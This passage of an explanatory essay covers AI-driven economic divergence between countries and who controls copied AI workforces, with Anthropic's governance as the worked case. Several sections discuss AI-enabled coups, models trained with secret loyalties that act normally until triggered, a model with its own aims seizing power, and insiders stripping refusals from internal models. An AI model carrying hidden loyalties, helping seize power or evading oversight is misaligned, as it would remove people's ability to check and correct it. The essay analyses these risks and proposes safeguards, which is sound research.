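Davidson also suggests that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though he thinks this is unlikely. If it began with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But he estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after human-level AI arrives.

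### Diffusion and other countries' supplies

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and people, most of which are outside the leading country. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance extending its chip controls against authoritarian states, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

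But copying would need to speed up along with invention. A follower with capable AI could use it to take a new machine apart and design a similar one. A follower without it would work at human speed, so the leader might replace the machine before the copy was ready.

Supply chains also give other countries leverage over the leader. ITIF (2025), an American technology-policy think tank, reports that Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips, while the US share was zero in 2022. The figures are old, but replacing such factories takes years. The Council on Foreign Relations expects some countries that don't benefit broadly from AI to keep leverage because they dominate one essential input. China has already used such leverage by cutting off shipments of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, the US commerce secretary said that resuming sales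 of Nvidia chips was necessary to restart them.

This makes an alliance a more plausible winner than one country, but also a more fragile one. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. If Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea left, the coalition would be less able to make chips, even if its share of output hardly changed.

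### Testing the model's assumptions

**Perfect substitution.** Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and gives the fraction of a deployment gap that reaches income as *w*<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + *w*<sup>ε</sup>), where *w* is AI labour relative to human labour, ε is (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. He concludes that the fraction approaches one as AI labour grows, which is true only if σ is above one. If σ is 2 and AI does ten times as much work as people, 76% of the gap reaches income. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used for weak links, less than 0.5% does. More copies would then give the leader almost no further advantage until AI could do the remaining tasks. A gap in technology would still reach income in full, because in this model better technology makes people more productive too.

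**Constant parameters.** A follower has more to copy when it is further behind, so catching up may get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap would then be very large but finite, rather than growing forever. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect a country's AI capacity to follow an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing when chips, electricity, water or skilled staff run short. Growth would continue for longer if the country could get these abroad. Their model is a causal diagram without estimated values, so it can't be used to predict when growth would slow.

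**Reliable AI.** The model leaves out misuse, loss of control and AI that pursues the wrong goals. A serious fault could force the leader to stop using an AI model that much of its economy depended on, and the bloc with the most copies would lose the most. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines a follower's catch-up time as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. Faster diffusion shortens that time, so a leader whose methods leak has less time to fix a fault before losing its lead.

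In Sytsma's model, the blocs don't trade goods or AI services, and there are no third countries. Selling AI abroad would raise the leader's income, which could pay for hardware, but it would also raise the follower's income. Which effect is larger depends on how the gains are divided, which the model doesn't include.

### American and Chinese models and chips in 2026

The evidence on models suggests that AI capabilities spread between countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The two findings are compatible, because the studies use different tests and a difference of a few per cent in scores can take months to make up.

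The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. That sevenfold ratio is a hardware gap of about 2 on Sytsma's scale, as large as the gap that the biggest head start in his simulations would produce by itself. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted this situation, in which China matches American models but the United States keeps far more computing capacity.

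China's own production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

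Much of this hardware gap comes from export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying chips they could afford. Lower revenue also contributes, as in Sytsma's hardware loop, where the leader gets ahead in hardware by earning more. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A political decision to loosen the controls can narrow the gap quickly. According to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any it had allowed before.

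More chips could matter a great deal to China because it has a better electricity supply than the United States. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States every year since 2010. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates both economies and finds that the United States keeps its lead while AI mainly assists workers. Once AI agents produce independently, their number and ability matter more, and China could catch up with or even overtake the United States. To do so, China would have to add agents quickly, which the chip shortage currently prevents.

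It is also unclear whether China puts AI to use faster than the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of adoption in the two countries contradict each other. A disruption in Taiwan would hurt both, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply.

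## Judging who controls the copied workforce

Rulers and owners have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse, leave or report what they saw. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and Kapp fled after four days. He would not have needed the civil servants or the workers if AI copies could have run the ministries, railways and power stations for him.

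The same dependence may have given ordinary people influence in calmer times. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe the argument that industry made it worthwhile to educate workers and gather them in cities, where they could organise and strike for political rights. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do all human work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that can replace labour weakens society's incentives to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge.

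Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little, especially the elderly. But those countries still depend on working taxpayers, most of whom expect to grow old, so these payments are weak evidence about what a government would do if it depended on hardly anyone.

In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. This is harmless for most tasks, but it means one fewer person knows what the task was for.

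### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. One danger is a workforce loyal to a single leader. A president or general who replaced officials and soldiers with obedient AI would no longer have to persuade people to break the law.

A developer's staff could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. If the army and the ministries then adopted the model, that person would have agents inside all of them. A third danger is exclusive access. A few people with much better AI than anyone else could use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design before others could defend themselves.

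These advantages could help an elected leader gradually dismantle the courts and legislature, officers carry out a military coup, or a private group build its own armed force. The advantages can also be combined. For example, a company executive with exclusive access to a strong model could use it to hide loyalties in the models the company sells.

Most of the proposed remedies are rules about who may tell AI to do what. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including their own executives, and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments would require military AI to obey the law, buy it from several suppliers, and let legislatures and courts see how officials use it. More than one group would have access to the strongest capabilities.

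No coup of this kind has happened, so the case rests on how armies and governments work and on what future AI may be able to do. It doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. But a commenter on the report's online version points out that a coup leader would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left to check it. A model with other aims could then take power for itself. That risk ought to deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one would create the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup.

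### One disposition in every copy

A leader can never be sure of the loyalty of everyone in an army of a million people, because each person has their own loyalties. A million copies of one model all have the same trained disposition, so they all start out honest if training made the model honest, and they share any defect it left.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an owner could select for loyalty among emulations, the software copies of human brains that Hanson called uploads. The owner could save an emulation in different states, test copies of each exhaustively in staged situations, and keep the most loyal state. Because experience might later change a copy's values, the owner would delete it after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism"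 if they are willing to be deleted for a shared aim.

Such a group could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies that all share the same convictions, perhaps with one official for every resident. Shulman points out that a state could use these copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a totalitarian one permanent.

He also sees a possible benefit, since treaties on dangerous technology might become easier to enforce. Two governments that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone, the teams could send only short public messages, and regular resets would stop them from carrying secrets home. Each country could then admit inspectors without exposing its defences.

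The part of this argument about resets fits current models better than emulations, because a new copy of a model normally starts from the same weights with an empty working memory, and nobody has to persuade it to accept a reset. The part about tested loyalty fits less well. Shulman assumed that tests and direct observation of the software could give a clear picture of an emulation's loyalties, but today's developers can't read a model's loyalties from its weights with that confidence, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

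Copies with identical weights don't always behave identically. Two copies can act for opposing sides in a negotiation because their users gave them different instructions, and a copy with a long record of one job may behave differently from a new one. If a model is trained to obey whoever is using it, its copies share that disposition but work for many different people. A forecaster who calls a copied workforce loyal has to say whether it is trained to favor the user, the developer, the law or some particular person when they conflict.

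Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when important institutions depend on the same models, their failures can become correlated. They offer this as a reason for concern and don't measure how correlated real failures are. Suppose 1,000 public offices each face a 1% chance of a serious AI failure this year. If they use unrelated models, about ten will probably fail, and the other 990 can help. If they all use one model with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that affects everyone, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together, leaving nobody to help. The average number of failures is ten in both cases. An advantage of a shared model is that the developer can repair every copy with one new file.

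### A decision in an organisation of 10,000 people

Suppose the director of a security agency with 10,000 employees wants to search citizens' private messages for supporters of the opposition. The search is illegal. The agency at first has no AI and later has 2 million copies of one model.

| Work | People who must cooperate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the search | 5 | 2 |
| Legal and financial approval | 15 | 1 |
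| Writing the software | 80 | 0 |
| Reading and sorting the messages | 280 | 0 |
| Running the computers and granting access | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 6 |

If 400 people each have an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody does is 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or 1.8%. With six people it is 94%. If each person has only a 0.1% chance, the figures are 67% and 99.4%. Neither calculation is exact, because real people influence one another. A director who needs only six people can also pick the most loyal. The director no longer needs the consent of the other 9,994 employees for this decision, even if they still come to work.

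If there is a 50% chance that the model's training makes the copies refuse this order, the chance that the search goes ahead unexposed falls from 94% to 47%. Running more copies doesn't lower it further, because they would all give the same answer, so 2 million copies reduce the chance only as much as one additional person with a 50% chance of refusing. A check of the work by a different developer's model, with its own 50% chance of objecting, would lower the figure to 24% if the two models' decisions were independent.

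The agency could restore the lost check with far fewer than 394 people. If the computers ran such a search only after a judge and an outside inspector had both approved it, and each had a 90% chance of blocking an illegal request, the director's chance of success would fall to 0.9%, lower than when the plan needed 400 employees. But this works only if the director can't dismiss the judge or the inspector, or run the copies without them. Anyone assessing a real organisation should therefore count the people who can stop a decision and whom its leader can't replace, rather than rely on the size of its staff.

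### Weights, chips, instructions and income

Whoever controls the weights can copy, change or delete the model. Whoever controls the chips can start and stop copies. Whoever controls the instructions decides what the copies do and whose orders take priority, and whoever controls the income decides who gets what the copies earn. One person could hold all four kinds of control, but in late 2026 different groups hold them. The table shows who holds each kind for Anthropic's model Claude.

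| Control over | Main holders | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic's management | The board, security against theft |
| Chips | Amazon, Google and other suppliers | Contracts, electricity, governments |
| Instructions | Anthropic, then customers within its rules | The model's training, evaluators, law |
| Income | Shareholders, after suppliers and staff | Taxes, the founders' pledges |

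**Weights.** Anthropic's management answers to a board chosen by two small groups. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

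The founders vote that share as a group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Four founders are therefore enough to decide an ordinary shareholder vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two could decide if only three were left.

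Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has four trustees and one empty seat. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, which was for the trust to choose one of five directors at first and three eventually, and to get advance notice of some important board actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust now picks four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't stop company decisions in general. They can replace directors who let management misuse the model weights, but only after they learn of the misuse.

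Others may be able to override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can override it together, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. He thinks the trustees look suited to good corporate governance but not to judging AI safety. In June, before the filing was public, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the company's charter at the time and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders can't fully check how secure the trustees' position is.

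Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Similarly, OpenAI has a body with a public mission that controls a public benefit corporation. OpenAI made an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, but one critic quoted in Fortune thinks the company might ask to change the agreement if it got in the way of a share sale.

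**Chips.** Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that carry no vote except where the law requires one. They have more direct power as its suppliers, because copies can't run without computers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure. The contracts limit what the suppliers can do for commercial reasons, but a government could order them to stop supplying Anthropic.

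Anthropic trains Claude and sets the rules within which business customers and users can instruct it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Evaluators like these can warn the board, the government and the public, but they can't stop a copy.

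The law offers limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it protects some employees who report dangers. But it defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and damage from weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by AI or loss of control, so secret political use of a model might not qualify. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a loyal AI workforce could do the most harm.

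**Income.** Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. A public-benefit fund has 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company. At that ratio, the seven founders together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the income and 50.1% of the general vote. Their giving would therefore distribute income from copied labour but not control over the copies.

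Anthropic's arrangements are unusual, but it is fairly common for some shareholders to have more voting power than their ownership stake. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. With open-weight models, anyone with enough chips controls both the weights and the instructions, so no company board could stop a government from training its own copies to be loyal to it.

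### When the best model stays inside the company

Most reasons to think that a small group couldn't use copied workers to take over depend on other people knowing what the leading developer can do. These reasons get weaker if the developer keeps its best model for its own use.

**Suppliers and states.** A developer that needs many more chips has to cooperate with the companies that make them. Greenblatt and Mallen, who research AI safety, give the example of OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Massively speeding up chip production would show the world how powerful AI had become. It would also take time, because factories are slow to build, and it would give ASML and the Netherlands a say in what happened next.

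But the developer may not need the extra chips. Greenblatt and Mallen estimate that if AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, there is about a 75% chance that a developer could then build AI capable of a takeover without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They put the chance that this would actually happen at about 60%. The developer might get there through a software intelligence explosion, a single large advance in algorithms, or existing chips it had already bought in sufficient numbers. These are personal estimates that they expect to revise. One commenter replied that past progress came from expanding hardware, algorithms and spending together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start advancing faster than the other two at exactly this point. If that is right, suppliers would have more influence than the estimates imply.

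Existing chips keep working if a supplier stops delivering new ones, but they stop at once if their electricity is cut. A cloud company or power supplier could therefore block a takeover even at a late stage. It would first have to learn about the takeover, though, and it has little reason to look for one when the model is internal and secret.

A government can put pressure on a developer much sooner. In 2026, the US defence secretary sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to the press report *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such pressure is a check on a company's leaders, but if the government's own leaders are trying to seize power, they could use it to force a developer to help them.

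**Rival developers.** As long as several companies have similar models, one company's AI can find the security flaws that another's would exploit, and customers can leave a supplier they distrust. Korinek and Vipra expect concentration in the market for AGI to turn into political and social power, so they see competition policy as a check on power as well as a way to lower prices. Rivals offer less protection against a model with a secret loyalty if every ministry has bought that same model. If the leading company keeps its best model secret, rivals may misjudge how far behind they are.

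**Models that refuse.** A developer that trains one model to refuse unlawful orders can copy it to get a whole workforce that refuses them, without having to find a million brave people. Unlike soldiers, the copies have no families for a dictator to threaten. But they also lack the fear of prison that gives soldiers a reason to disobey a plainly illegal order.

To refuse an unlawful order, the model must also recognise that it is unlawful. In a disputed election, two people may each claim to be president, and a copy that sees only a routine part of a larger plan may have no reason to object. Whoever controls the weights can also train the model not to refuse, and developers commonly make versions for testing that lack the usual safeguards. Customers can test how a released model responds to illegal orders, but they can't test a model that never leaves the company. The staff who could remove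 that model's refusals may also be the people giving the orders.

Copies work on computers that can store every instruction and action, whereas people can conspire without leaving a record. Suppose an organisation's copies complete 100 million tasks in a year, and 5,000 of these belong to an illegal project. If an inspector reads a random 0.1% of the records, the sample will contain five incriminating ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is only 0.7%. Even if the inspector recognises just half of the incriminating records, the chance of finding none is 8%. At three minutes each, reading the 100,000 records takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half people working full time for a year.

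This could make a copied workforce easier to supervise than a human one, and of the four checks it may be the easiest to preserve when a model stays internal. The calculation requires complete records that the organisation's leaders can't alter, and an inspector who can choose the sample. If the leaders can leave one group of copies out of the records, reading more of the rest won't help. METR's staff inside Anthropic are closer to this arrangement than evaluators who see only a finished model, but there are only six of them, and they are there because the company agreed. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will have embedded evaluators whatever others do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry slows down too.

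### Sharing the income when labour becomes capital

When an owner replaces employees with copies, the money that paid their wages goes to the owners of the model and the chips. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation will probably make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistribute heavily. Capital today mostly complements labour, so workers become more valuable when capital becomes plentiful. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to make capital a substitute for labour instead.

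The elasticity of substitution determines which of these happens. Suppose capital starts with 30% of income and becomes 100 times as plentiful, while the number of workers stays the same. The standard formula then gives capital 0.4% of income if the elasticity is 0.5, and 81% if it is 2. In the second case, workers' share falls from 70% to 19%, but total output rises nearly 14-fold, so the average wage is 3.7 times what it was. Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy, as Hanson predicted, only if copies replace people almost perfectly.

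Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) questions whether labour's share will go to zero and whether a global tax on capital is almost the only remedy. The answers depend on how easily machines replace people, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up bearing the tax. These doubts matter less for judging who has control. If capital received 81% of income and a few families owned most of the capital, those families could have great political influence even while everyone's wages rose.

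Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing money raised by a government by how much control they give people over the capital itself. They leave aside how the government would raise the money. The last column shows how their ordering applies if the government stops paying.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | What people could do if payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Ask the owners to resume |
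| Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates | Vote for another government |
| Sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares for the public | The state, as a shareholder | Vote for a government that runs the fund differently |
| Universal basic capital, which gives each person assets | Citizens, as shareholders | Keep collecting dividends and voting their shares |
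| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, with physical control | Switch machines off |

Among existing funds, Alaska's pays cash to residents and Norway's finances public services. A fund can still collect dividends from a company that moves abroad, where a tax may not reach it. It can also give one government all the votes that come with the fund's shares. That could give citizens more influence than millions of scattered shareholders have, or help a leader who wants to dominate the economy.

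People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital instead of cash. Some people might save too little or invest badly, and managing everyone's capital together may be cheaper. The reason most relevant to power is that one person's ownership can protect others. In a world where the rich could mobilise self-replicating drones, widely held capital would make it harder for any of them to dominate, but someone deciding whether to sell a few shares has little reason to consider how the sale affects other people's protection.

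Owning shares protects people only to the extent that the shares carry votes. If a government gave its citizens every ordinary share in Anthropic after the offering, the citizens would receive much of the company's income but have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and they would elect none of the trust's directors. Anyone proposing to share AI capital should therefore specify how the votes would be allocated.

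Timing also affects how much there is to share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a growing resource, and find that the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. If AI capital grew 30% a year, it would reach 13.8 times its original size in ten years. A tax that took 10 percentage points of that growth each year would reduce this to 6.2 times. Patient people would therefore tax lightly at first. But this assumes they could still collect the tax later, when the owners might be far more powerful than the government. The risk of losing political control is therefore a reason to take a share early.

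Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch partly to show how far the idea of control could be taken. It would give citizens back something like the power to strike. If 100 million citizens could each switch off an equal part of an economy's machines, 20 million of them could together stop a fifth of production. Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks in attaching such devices to critical infrastructure. If all the switches used the same software, a single flaw could let an attacker shut everything down, or let a government disable every switch at once.
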